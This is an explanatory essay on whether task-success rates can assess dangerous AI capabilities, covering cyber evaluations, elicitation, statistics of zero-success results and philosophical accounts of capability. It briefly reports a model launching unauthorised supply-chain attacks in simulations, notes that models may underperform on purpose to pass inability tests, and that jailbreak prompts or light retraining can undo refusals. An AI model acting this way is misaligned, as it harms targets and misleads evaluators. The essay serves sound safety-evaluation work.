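# Are task-success rates enough to assess dangerous capability?

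## How a dangerous-capability test produces its result

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. To test for one, evaluators give the model tasks connected with that harm and count how often it completes them. The result is usually a success rate, which is the share of attempts, at one task or a whole set, that meet a fixed pass condition. Developers use these rates to help decide whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it, and governments use them to check those decisions. It is less clear whether the rates are good enough for this purpose, because they can overstate or understate how useful a model would be to a real attacker.

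In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its forthcoming Astra model had done well enough on early tests that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level its safety framework keeps for models that can attack hardened systems unaided, so it stepped up testing of its safeguards and security controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, then ran a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12, and adds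 that AISI took them as support for OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models.

### Where the practice comes from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed tests for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers were already testing models for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, but very few tests addressed harms that large. Shevlane and colleagues wanted such tests because general-purpose models pick up abilities that their developers did not intend and often did not foresee. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to weapons acquisition, and wanted the results to inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders and how tightly to secure it.

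Shevlane and colleagues also separated capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. A model can have either without the other. The percentage in Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes a propensity, because it is how often the model launched attacks that nobody had authorised. The Zero Energy counts describe what the same model managed when testers gave it a target. The subject here is capability, with the working definition of what a model can do when someone equips it well and asks. Whether behaviour alone can define a capability is a harder question. Shevlane and colleagues gave capability so much weight for a practical reason, which was their rule of thumb that a model should be treated as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that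 it misbehaves by itself.

### One test from start to finish

The following test is invented, but published tests include similar steps. A company has trained a model and must decide whether to sell access to it.

The test begins with the choice of a threat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to settle first which decision the test will inform, because a missed danger may reach the public, while a false alarm holds back a useful product and reduces trust in later alarms. The company deliberately chooses an attacker with modest skills, an ordinary programmer with no security training who uses the model to break into a hospital's network and wipe its servers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends testing at least the threats that require the least sophisticated abilities, since a model that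 cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

The company won't test the model on a real hospital, so it writes forty proxy tasks, which are safe or inexpensive stand-ins for the harmful one. Each is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the evaluators hide a random string, the flag, in a practice system, and the model passes if it submits the string. Some tasks require the model to find a flaw in a program, others to exploit a flaw or to move from one machine to the next. Grading is automatic, which is much of the format's appeal. The test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is said to measure, depends on whether skill at these forty exercises amounts to skill at breaking into hospital systems.

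The next step is elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools, budget or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The company gives its model a command line, a web browser and software that returns the result of each action so that the model can try again. It also turns off the filters that would block hacking in the public product. AISI did the same in tests it described in August 2026, and allowed access to the open internet, reasoning that a capable human attacker would have it. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with a browser may look up a known flaw, in which case its success is not evidence that it can find new ones, but that removing the browser creates conditions few real attackers face.

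The company must also cap the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) that each attempt may use. It chooses two million. This cap can change the result. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the tasks in one cyber suite were solved only when the budget reached ten million tokens or more. With a smaller budget, the models would have seemed unable to do these tasks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) groups tools, settings and budget under "operational context", and a success rate describes how a model performs in one such context.

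A model's output varies from run to run, so the company runs each task ten times, for 400 attempts in all. The model passes four tasks every time, passes six tasks twice in ten attempts, and never passes the other thirty. Its average success rate is (4 × 10 + 6 × 2 + 30 × 0) / 400, or 13%. AISI reports this kind of average as one of the main statistics from its pre-release testing, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

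The same 400 attempts could also be summarized by the share of tasks the model solved at least once, which was ten of forty, or 25%. If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one pass in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so it has an 89% chance of solving a task at least once in ten attempts if it passes that task one time in five. Evaluators publish both kinds of figure. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% on one set of attack scenarios, and also reports that the model solved 20 of 22 narrower challenges at least once. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry unnoticed for a few dollars needs only one success, while someone who would be exposed by the first failure needs a high success rate per attempt.

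Pass-or-fail scoring also doesn't count partial progress. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts but got through 22 steps on average. That average may be more worrying than the success rate if a human attacker could supply the missing steps.

Finally, the company compares its 13% with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. It had set the threshold at 20% because junior security staff scored that on the same tasks without AI. Goemans and colleagues favour such baselines, taken from people of known skill, though they warn that volunteers in a study lack a real attacker's motives and constraints. In their own worked example, Gekker and colleagues set the threshold at success in 10% of attempts, and they want everyone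 to agree on the threshold before the results are known. Because the model scored below the 20% threshold, the company releases it with its ordinary safeguards.

The statistical uncertainty alone should have made it hesitate. The forty tasks are a sample of those it could have written, and pass rates vary so much between tasks (a standard deviation of about 0.30) that the standard error of the average is 0.30/√40, or nearly 5 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 4% to 22%, which includes the threshold. The 400 attempts are not independent, because ten attempts at the same task mostly give the same information. Treating them as independent would narrow the interval to 10% to 16% and make the result look conclusive.

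### From success to danger, and from failure to safety

Even with perfect statistics, the company could draw two different conclusions from its results, and they need different support. It might conclude from the tasks the model passed that the model is dangerous. That is justified only if the model passed through skill rather than remembered answers, the skill carries over from practice systems to a defended hospital, and it gives an attacker something that existing tools did not. Or the company might conclude from the tasks the model failed that the model is safe. That is justified only if the company elicited the model's best performance, considered every threat that matters, and chose tasks that are essential to any successful attack.

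*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success establishes a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because a better set-up may always turn the failure into a success. The paper gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a benchmark, but 71% when other researchers gave it better supporting software.

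A success rate establishes a minimum level of capability only on tasks like those tested. As Barnett and Thiergart say, a model that answers 60% of a question set correctly will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from the set. A failure is evidence against a capability to the extent that a capable model would have passed, which depends on how hard the evaluators tried to get the model to succeed. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, AISI was careful in interpreting both successes and failures. It concluded from the completed attacks that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It went no further because the test range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also failed a range built around industrial control systems, but AISI did not conclude that it was bad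 at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part and never properly reached them.

The formal version of reasoning from failure is the inability argument, that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even when fully elicited. Goemans and colleagues chose it for their template as the simplest and best understood argument for safety, and in 2024 developers largely relied on it, openly or not. The template replaces the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk with a claim about particular attackers and targets, then one about proxy tasks, and finally one about scores. The developer has to defend each substitution. Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail: evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks the model does badly at, a hostile state may have private data that would train the model to do better,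 or the model may underperform on purpose. Part of their remedy is to set thresholds low enough to leave a margin of safety. The argument can no longer be made for GPT-6.2 Astra and cyberattack, but it still matters for any model that fails the capability tests.

### The assumptions underneath

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that failed tests can justify confidence in an existing model only if three conditions hold. The evaluators must have considered all the relevant threats, they must have elicited the model's abilities adequately, and the proxy tasks must be valid in the strict sense that failing the proxy implies failing the real task.

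That last condition is hard to meet. Anything able to carry out the attack would also have to pass the exercise, so the exercise must test a step that no attacker can avoid. The invented test does not do this. The programmer could ask the model for a convincing email to a hospital clerk, collect the clerk's password and log in. The model would not need to find or exploit a software flaw, so a score of zero on all forty tasks would not rule out this attack.

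A success indicates danger only if a model that passes the test could also carry out the real attack. The same task seldom supports both this inference and the one from failure to safety. An easy test of a skill the attack requires is good for ruling out danger, because a model that fails it can't carry out the attack, but passing it is weak evidence of danger. Passing a full simulation of a defended network is much stronger evidence. Zero Energy is a demanding test of this second kind, so the GPT-6 results on it are strong evidence of danger, while GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there would be a poor reason to call that model harmless.

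Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, provided that evaluators understand the threats as well as attackers do and have better access to the model. They see no current way to justify them for a system acting on its own, which might find routes no human would think of. Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, for instance that milder "precursor" abilities always appear before the dangerous ones, with a wide enough gap for a scheduled test to take place in between. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions, outside experts to review them, and regulators to stop development where the justification is inadequate. Goemans and colleagues agree that the assumptions should be stated openly and that some may prove false. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, because they expect even an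 imperfect explicit argument to improve decisions, with cautious thresholds and monitoring after release to reduce the effect of some errors.

Even with sound elicitation and a complete list of threats, an average over forty exercises can hide much about the model's ability. Shevlane and colleagues describe the long-horizon planning that worried them as making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to obstacles, and carrying them out in new settings without much trial and error. The company's model may do well on exercises like those it trained on but fail to apply the skill to a hospital system unlike any of them. Its planning depth, the number of dependent steps ahead for which it can choose actions and stay on course, may be enough for a short exercise but not for a real intrusion. Its success may also lack robustness. Gekker and colleagues note that a different coding style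 or a few irrelevant lines can shift a model's success rate, so such changes may turn a reliable pass into a failure.

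## Whether capability can be defined by behaviour alone

Evaluators need to know what it means for a model to be able to do something before they can conclude anything about a capability from a success rate. AI researchers usually define ability by behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), for instance, defines capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. The paper uses capability rather than intelligence because people can observe and measure capability but don't agree on what intelligence is.

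In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) describe a more general version, which they call the orthodox analysis. On this analysis, a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, the tools and the settings that control the output's randomness. Harding and Sharadin think that practitioners work with this definition, whether or not they state it.

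The word "some" matters for elicitation. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better supporting software greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score. If capability is relative to a protocol, the model had a different capability in each set-up. On the orthodox analysis, it had the ability all along, and the weaker set-up hid most of it. The orthodox analysis is more useful for thinking about danger, because attackers choose their own set-up.

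Applying the orthodox analysis also requires deciding what counts as part of the model and what counts as a condition. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model, and treat filters, instructions and supporting software as conditions. They admit that the division is largely a convention, and they would count a network inside sufficiently complex software as a new model. Someone could therefore argue that GPT-4 Turbo's higher score belonged to a different system. A government worried about attackers can mostly ignore that argument, since attackers can write supporting software too.

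### Kevin and the Ming vases

Harding and Sharadin think a good definition of capability must meet three demands, which they illustrate with a man named Kevin who sorts Ming dynasty vases from forgeries.

The definition must take reliability into account. If Kevin correctly identifies one forgery, he may have guessed, so the tester should try him on many vases. Harding and Sharadin make the same point about models with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of writing any text, including working attack code, but it would be silly to credit it with that ability. They leave open how reliable a model must be, because for some harmful outputs even one success may be worrying.

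Evaluators usually measure reliability with an average. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) traces this practice to classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In this theory, the observed score is φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. The evaluator then treats the average over all the questions as the capability, which assumes that every question is equally informative. Item response theory instead accounts for how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, so two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates.

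Jo and Wilson also describe the cognitive diagnostic model, which treats ability as a list of separate skills that the test-taker either has or lacks. Some tasks require every skill. An intrusion might require an AI model to find a flaw, exploit it and then move to another machine, so a model with two of those skills could pass two-thirds of the single-skill exercises and never complete an intrusion. Other tasks require only one of several skills, as when an attacker can get in through either a software flaw or a stolen password. The average score on the exercises is the same whether the real attack needs all the skills or only one, but the danger is very different.

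Jo and Wilson also doubt that a model's errors are random. Changes in wording, settings or context shift its performance systematically, and benchmarks usually word each question in only one way. Adding more questions will not cancel out an error that affects them all in the same direction.

Harding and Sharadin also want the definition to separate competence from performance. Kevin may know his vases and still make mistakes in a dim room or when somebody distracts him. These conditions change his performance but not his competence. Harding and Sharadin's intuition is that some prompts similarly change how much of a model's ability shows, without changing the ability. For example, asking a model to reason step by step often raises its score, and "jailbreak" prompts can get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The orthodox analysis allows for this distinction because it requires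 a model to do well under only one set of conditions.

The orthodox analysis fails to meet their last demand, non-coincidence. Kevin might classify every vase correctly without being able to detect a forgery. He might remember these vases and their labels from before, or he might be separating battered vases from well-preserved ones in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Language models can succeed by similar accidents. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), for example, describes a film-review classifier that relied on actors' names.

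Harding and Sharadin would say that Kevin can detect forgeries by using his rule of thumb if it gave the right answer for every vase he could possibly encounter, even if an art historian would use a different method. They object only where the rule could misclassify a vase.

### What it means for a model to try

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin borrow an old idea from the philosophy of human action, that a person can do something if they would succeed when they tried. On their conditional analysis, a model can do X if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries" to do X. Carro and colleagues also cite this definition to explain why a model may fail an attempt and still have the ability.

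A model "tries" to add, in this sense, if adding is the best explanation of its output, better than repeating a number or guessing. This doesn't imply a will or an intention. A good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, so Harding and Sharadin propose a perturbation test. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task and stay the same when the evaluator changes anything else. A wrong answer can pass this test, since a model can try to add and get the sum wrong.

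The worked example for the test is 23 + 34. A model asked for the sum answers 57. It also answers 57 if the user first tells it to output 57 whatever the question, and it may answer 57 if told to output a random number between 50 and 60. All three answers would earn full marks. The table gives the expected outputs after each kind of change.

| Instruction to the model | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Best explanation of the 57 |
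|---|---|---|---|
| Give the sum of 23 + 34 | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | Repeating a number |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Picking at random |

Repeating the number fails because the answer should have changed to 58. Random picking usually fails because the answer changes when only the wording has changed. One rewording can miss this, since a random pick from these eleven numbers has a 1 in 11 chance of being 57 again. Its chance of passing three independent rewordings is 1 in 1,331.

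Harding and Sharadin build the test into an evaluation protocol with five steps. For the ability to add, it would run as follows.

1. The evaluator fixes what will count as adding and generates many problems, for example 100 pairs of two-digit numbers, including 23 and 34, with the correct sum as the pass condition.
2. The evaluator chooses several sets of background conditions, such as a bare question, a prompt with worked examples and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.
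3. The model answers all 100 problems under each set of conditions.
4. The evaluator applies a perturbation test chosen in advance to each answer and discards those that adding does not explain. For the answer 57, this means changing 23 to 24 and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34".
5. The evaluator works out how often the remaining answers are right. If the model succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, it can add. If it does so under none of them, it cannot.

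Suppose the model gets 80 of the 100 sums right with the bare question. The evaluator discards 20 answers, of which 5 are right and 15 are wrong. Most of the wrong ones are the same refusal to do arithmetic, whatever the numbers in the sum. Of the 80 answers left, 75 are right, so the model succeeds in 94% of its attempts, compared with an ordinary success rate of 80%.

This difference can be much larger for harmful tasks, because developers train models to refuse them. A model that refuses 95 of 100 requests for attack code and writes working code for the other 5 has a success rate of 5%, even though it succeeded every time it tried. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human ratings mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful tasks and has little effect on how well it does them. Their evidence is that a little further training, or a suitable prompt, can undo the refusals. They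 are also wary of ability claims based on a narrow range of attempts. Five requests would be a very narrow range, and the model may have accepted only the easy ones.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis has trouble with a model whose training has worked so perfectly that no prompt can get it to try the task. The model might succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it still has the ability. They suggest a repair from the literature on human abilities, which is to require that the model have some action practically available to it that would lead to success if tried. An action is available to a language model to the extent that the model has a real probability of producing the necessary text.

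The discard rule also makes fragile skill hard to classify. Suppose a model finds the flaws in 40 of 100 programs, and still finds them after the evaluator renames the variables. Its answers on the other 60 are wrong and change with every renaming. Those 60 answers fail the perturbation test, so the protocol discards them and the model scores 100% on the remaining 40. That score may be useful to someone who wants to know whether the model has any real skill at finding flaws, but someone estimating how often an attack would work needs the original 40%. An evaluator should therefore publish both numbers and the share of answers discarded.

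### Where the perturbation test runs out

Harding and Sharadin admit several limits. Some tasks may allow no irrelevant changes. In translation, for example, almost any change to the source sentence should change the result. Evaluators may also disagree about how much they must reword a question before a remembered answer stops helping.

In a test of cyber skill, one natural perturbation is to remove the flaw from a program. A model that understands the flaw should then stop reporting it, while a model reciting a well-known exploit may continue. Another is to rename the functions, which should make no difference. But Harding and Sharadin's test requires the same output after an irrelevant change, and a model rarely writes the same attack code twice. The evaluator would have to compare what the code does, which requires judging which differences matter.

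Behaviour also can't establish which process produced it, because another process could have produced the same answers no matter how many perturbations a model passes. Testers can assume a good deal about how human minds work, but Harding and Sharadin warn against making the same assumptions about models. Their test can't distinguish two abilities that would lead to the same behaviour under all conditions. They conclude that evaluators may sometimes have to look at a model's internal states, particularly if the model tries a task in only a few cases. Their general definition allows this because it requires the best explanation of an output, and the perturbation test is only one way to find that explanation.

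### Ability in general and ability in a particular place

Suppose Kevin has memorised a collection of vases, and an auctioneer hires him to check only vases from that collection. He will do the job perfectly. Harding and Sharadin say that he lacks the generic ability to detect Ming forgeries but has a deployment-specific one, meaning an ability in the setting where he will work. Similarly, a model that recites answers from its training data has a deployment-specific ability in any setting where no new questions come up.

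A model can also have the generic ability without the deployment-specific one. Harding and Sharadin imagine a content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model can still produce such outputs, but the product that includes the filter cannot. Testers who want to assess the model therefore turn the filters off, so their results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the model.

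To test for a deployment-specific ability, an evaluator has to choose tasks like those the model will be given, hold fixed whatever users cannot change, and use only perturbations that could occur in that deployment. Users of a chatbot on a company's website can often change only the prompt, while anyone with a copy of a model's weights, whether published or stolen, can change almost everything.

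The distinction implies that a memorised success can still matter. Suppose a model has memorised an exploit for a program that thousands of hospitals still run unpatched. It has shown no generic ability to find flaws, and a perturbation test that moved the flaw would reveal this, but it can still attack those hospitals. An evaluator who dismisses the success as a coincidence is considering only the model's skill and overlooks this danger.

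### A machine that looks everything up

The best-known argument against defining mental abilities by behaviour is a thought experiment about a machine with an enormous memory. The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, has a judge exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) considers an improved version of the idea that such a test could define intelligence. In this version, conversational intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

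Block then describes a machine with that capacity. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds the listed conversations that match the exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine always responds sensibly, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produced it.

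A perturbation test wouldn't expose this machine, because its list already includes the conversations where the judge writes 24 instead of 23 and where she writes "plus".

Block was arguing about intelligence, and he grants that his machine, which replies by looking up stored conversations, has the capacity to answer sensibly. If a criminal asked it how to break into a hospital network, and the matching conversation contained a working plan, the criminal would get the plan. The example therefore gives no reason to think that a dangerous capability requires any particular process inside the system.

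Evaluators can learn more from another of Block's examples. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, which makes him look like a genius. His results are real, but they are a poor guide to how he would play one opponent with nobody to copy. An evaluator who knew about the copying would predict the result of that game differently.

#### The size of the table

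Many replies to Block start from the size of his list. His own rough estimate is 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott put the number of branching points at about 10^22278 for a conversation of 50 exchanges. Block answers that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because one conceivable exception is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is. Evaluators, however, only have to judge systems that somebody can build.

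In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replaces conversation with addition. He imagines a person who cannot add, alone in a room with a book, who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return each sum. The book could contain every answer, so that the person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on. This person isn't adding, but the example shows how much the book's size matters. It would need 10^200 entries, and Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100. A partial book with 10^20 entries would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing the answer to a randomly chosen list.

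Levesque then describes a book that could exist. It is little more than a pamphlet, with a table of single-digit sums and a few procedures for using it. The person adds the digits in the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of the total, carries the rest to the next column, and repeats this until all ten columns are done. Levesque argues that someone who memorises this book has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition. Correct answers to long, unpredictable sums are therefore good evidence of a general method, because no one could have memorised the answers to every possible sum.

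The reply is much weaker for a fixed test. A table for forty known exercises needs only forty entries, and a large model has room for far more. The size of the required table rules out stored answers only if the evaluator can draw new tasks from a range too large to store. A system without the general ability could also succeed without a complete table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that ruling out a lookup table does not rule out every other kind of imitation, and Block suggested a hybrid machine that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks for covering the gaps.

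#### Whether the table is really unintelligent

Some philosophers would accept that Block's machine is intelligent. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, gives a reason to take this view seriously. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert that program into a table with the same outputs, much as software engineers store results in advance to make a program faster. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, we could not deny that the table has them just because it is a table.

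McDermott also notes that the table works only if the conversation has a fixed time limit and the judges do not compare notes. Every conversation uses the same table, so comparing notes might reveal it. Evaluators can break both conditions by varying the length of a task and comparing transcripts from many runs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating success in a Turing test as evidence that makes intelligence more likely. Many long sessions with skilled questioners are better evidence than one short session with a beginner. Dangerous-capability tests can use the same approach without settling any question about machine minds, because each additional success on a varied set of unfamiliar tasks makes it less likely that the system is relying on stored answers.

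### Whether only behaviour matters for harm

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary systems that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who thinks test performance is understanding will rank LOOK-UP higher, but someone who thinks it is only evidence of understanding may prefer EQUATION, because the formula describes how distance depends on time.

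We can find an important difference between the systems from their behaviour alone. Given a time that is missing from the list, EQUATION still gives a good answer, while LOOK-UP gives none. Chen and colleagues point out that an account based only on abilities can therefore rank EQUATION higher, as long as the ability includes generalising to new cases.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet made a related distinction between skill at a task and the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Developers can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice data, so a high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless one knows how much of each the system was given. Chollet's measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new task differs from that experience.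 He designed the ARC benchmark, a set of visual puzzles, to test how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

If two models each solve half of the forty exercises in a cyber test, one after practising on 10,000 similar exercises and the other after only ten, Chollet would call the second model more intelligent. A defender facing a familiar kind of attack has equal reason to fear both. The difference matters if an attacker wants help with something new, because the model that learned from ten examples is more likely to learn it.

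Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more behavioural view in their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, which proposes a way to rank progress towards artificial general intelligence. One of its principles is to focus on capabilities, not processes. A system doesn't have to think like a human or be conscious to qualify, and nobody yet knows how to measure consciousness. The paper also includes the ability to learn new tasks among the capabilities a general system must have.

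The principle that behaviour alone defines capability is even more persuasive when applied to danger. If a program wipes a hospital's servers, patients suffer the same harm whether the program understood the network or followed a list of instructions. A lookup table of working attacks is dangerous to every system it covers, and an evaluator who lowered the table's danger rating because it had no "real" skill would be making a serious mistake.

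This defence works for the tasks in the test. Suppose the table contains attacks for 30 of the 40 exercises and so scores 75%, while a model with a general method for finding flaws scores 50%. The table is the better attacker on those exercises. Now suppose that only 5% of hospital systems have a flaw in the table. The table will succeed on 5% of them, while the model may still succeed about half the time if its method carries over. The test would then have ranked the two systems in the wrong order for the attack the evaluators were worried about, and they could not have known this from the two scores.

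A behaviourist can fairly reply that attacks on hospitals are behaviour too. On this view, a dangerous capability is everything a system would do across all the targets and conditions an attacker could give it. I see no good objection to that as a definition of danger. Block's machine is not a counterexample, because two systems that would behave identically in every attack would do identical harm. But evaluators can observe only a sample of that behaviour, so they need some reason to believe that whatever produced the successes in the sample will also work elsewhere.

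Evaluators can get part of that reason from more behavioural tests. If they rewrite the forty exercises so that each has a new flaw, the table's success rate drops from 75% to zero, while the general model's should stay near 50%. This perturbation test measures only behaviour, yet it reveals a difference that the original success rate concealed. The fact that success rates can mislead is therefore a reason to run a wider range of tests, but not by itself a reason to stop judging models by what they do. The case for also looking inside the model is that evaluators can rewrite only so many exercises, and an attacker may need help with one the evaluators never thought of.

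## What a low or zero score shows

In the invented hospital test, the model failed all ten attempts at thirty of the forty exercises. Ten failures are weak evidence that the model can't do an exercise. If it passes an exercise with probability p, and its attempts are independent, it fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10, which is about 5% when p is 26%. So if a model could pass each of thirty exercises about a quarter of the time, it would probably still fail all ten attempts at one or two of them.

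### The bound after zero successes

Drug researchers have the same problem when nobody in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, calculate the highest side-effect rate that is still plausible after such a result. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has the side effect is (1 − p)^n. They set this equal to α, the risk of error they will accept, and solve for p, which gives 1 − α^(1/n). With α at 5%, the answer is close to 3/n for samples above about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

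For a model that fails 128 independent attempts, the bound is 2.3%. Someone who could make 200 independent attempts at that success rate would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of failures.

| Straight failures in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
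| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

The evaluator would need about 11,700 failures in a row to bring the last column below 5%, nearly sixty times as many attempts as the attacker makes. Few evaluators could afford that on a task that costs several dollars a run.

The bound is the highest rate the data allow, and the real rate may be far lower or zero. An evaluator who watches the model get stuck at the first step every time has good reason to think the rate is that low. But it is a mistake to report zero as if it were a measurement, and the usual formulas make that mistake easy. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that after no successes the estimated standard error is also zero, so the result looks perfectly precise.

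Researchers who study training often need a cut-off for saying that a model cannot do a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 straight failures, and *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) uses 256. These cut-offs are reasonable for comparing a model before and after training, but they are too lax for assessing danger, because an attacker with 200 attempts might be almost certain to complete some of the tasks counted as impossible.

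### When attempts are not independent

Pooling the company's 300 failures gives an upper bound of 1% (three divided by 300), but only on the average success rate across the thirty exercises, not on the rate for each one. The average would be 0.9% if the success rate were 26% on one exercise and zero on the other twenty-nine, and an attacker may need only that one.

Failures can also share a cause. If a misconfigured tool blocked the model in all 128 runs, the failures don't show whether the model could do the task with a working tool. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a trial with no bad events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. Similarly, AI evaluators can read the transcripts of failed runs to check that the model had a fair chance to succeed.

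An attacker's attempts may not be independent either. Suppose the 2.3% is an average over hospitals, and the model always breaks into 2.3% of them and never into the rest. Two hundred attempts at one randomly chosen hospital would then have a 2.3% chance of any success, while one attempt at each of 200 hospitals would have a 99% chance of at least one. Later attempts would also fail if a defender noticed the first failed attempt and fixed the vulnerability.

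If each attempt has its own probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to forecast harmful answers that small tests miss. The researchers generated large sets of requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and calculated how likely each request was to draw out harmful information. Many requests that appeared to fail had a small probability of working. The highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests, so the researchers could extrapolate from the ten highest in a small sample. Their forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts, using 30% of a set of 7,725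 requests to forecast the other 70%.

An evaluator with such probabilities can learn something even from a test in which nothing went wrong. But the method assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and it needs the least computation when the harmful output is a specific short text, unlike an intrusion that takes thousands of commands.

### Attackers who can retry and attackers who can't

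Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts at a task, and pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats pass@k as a measure of capability and pass^k as a measure of reliability. In its example, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of about 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%.

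An attacker who can try the same hospital all night, or a thousand hospitals once each, cares about pass@k. But if an attacker has only one chance to take over eight machines in a row, and any failure sets off an alarm, the relevant measure is pass^8. If the model succeeds on each machine 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%, so the operation fails more often than it succeeds. That should reassure a defender only if they have alarms that reliably detect failed attempts.

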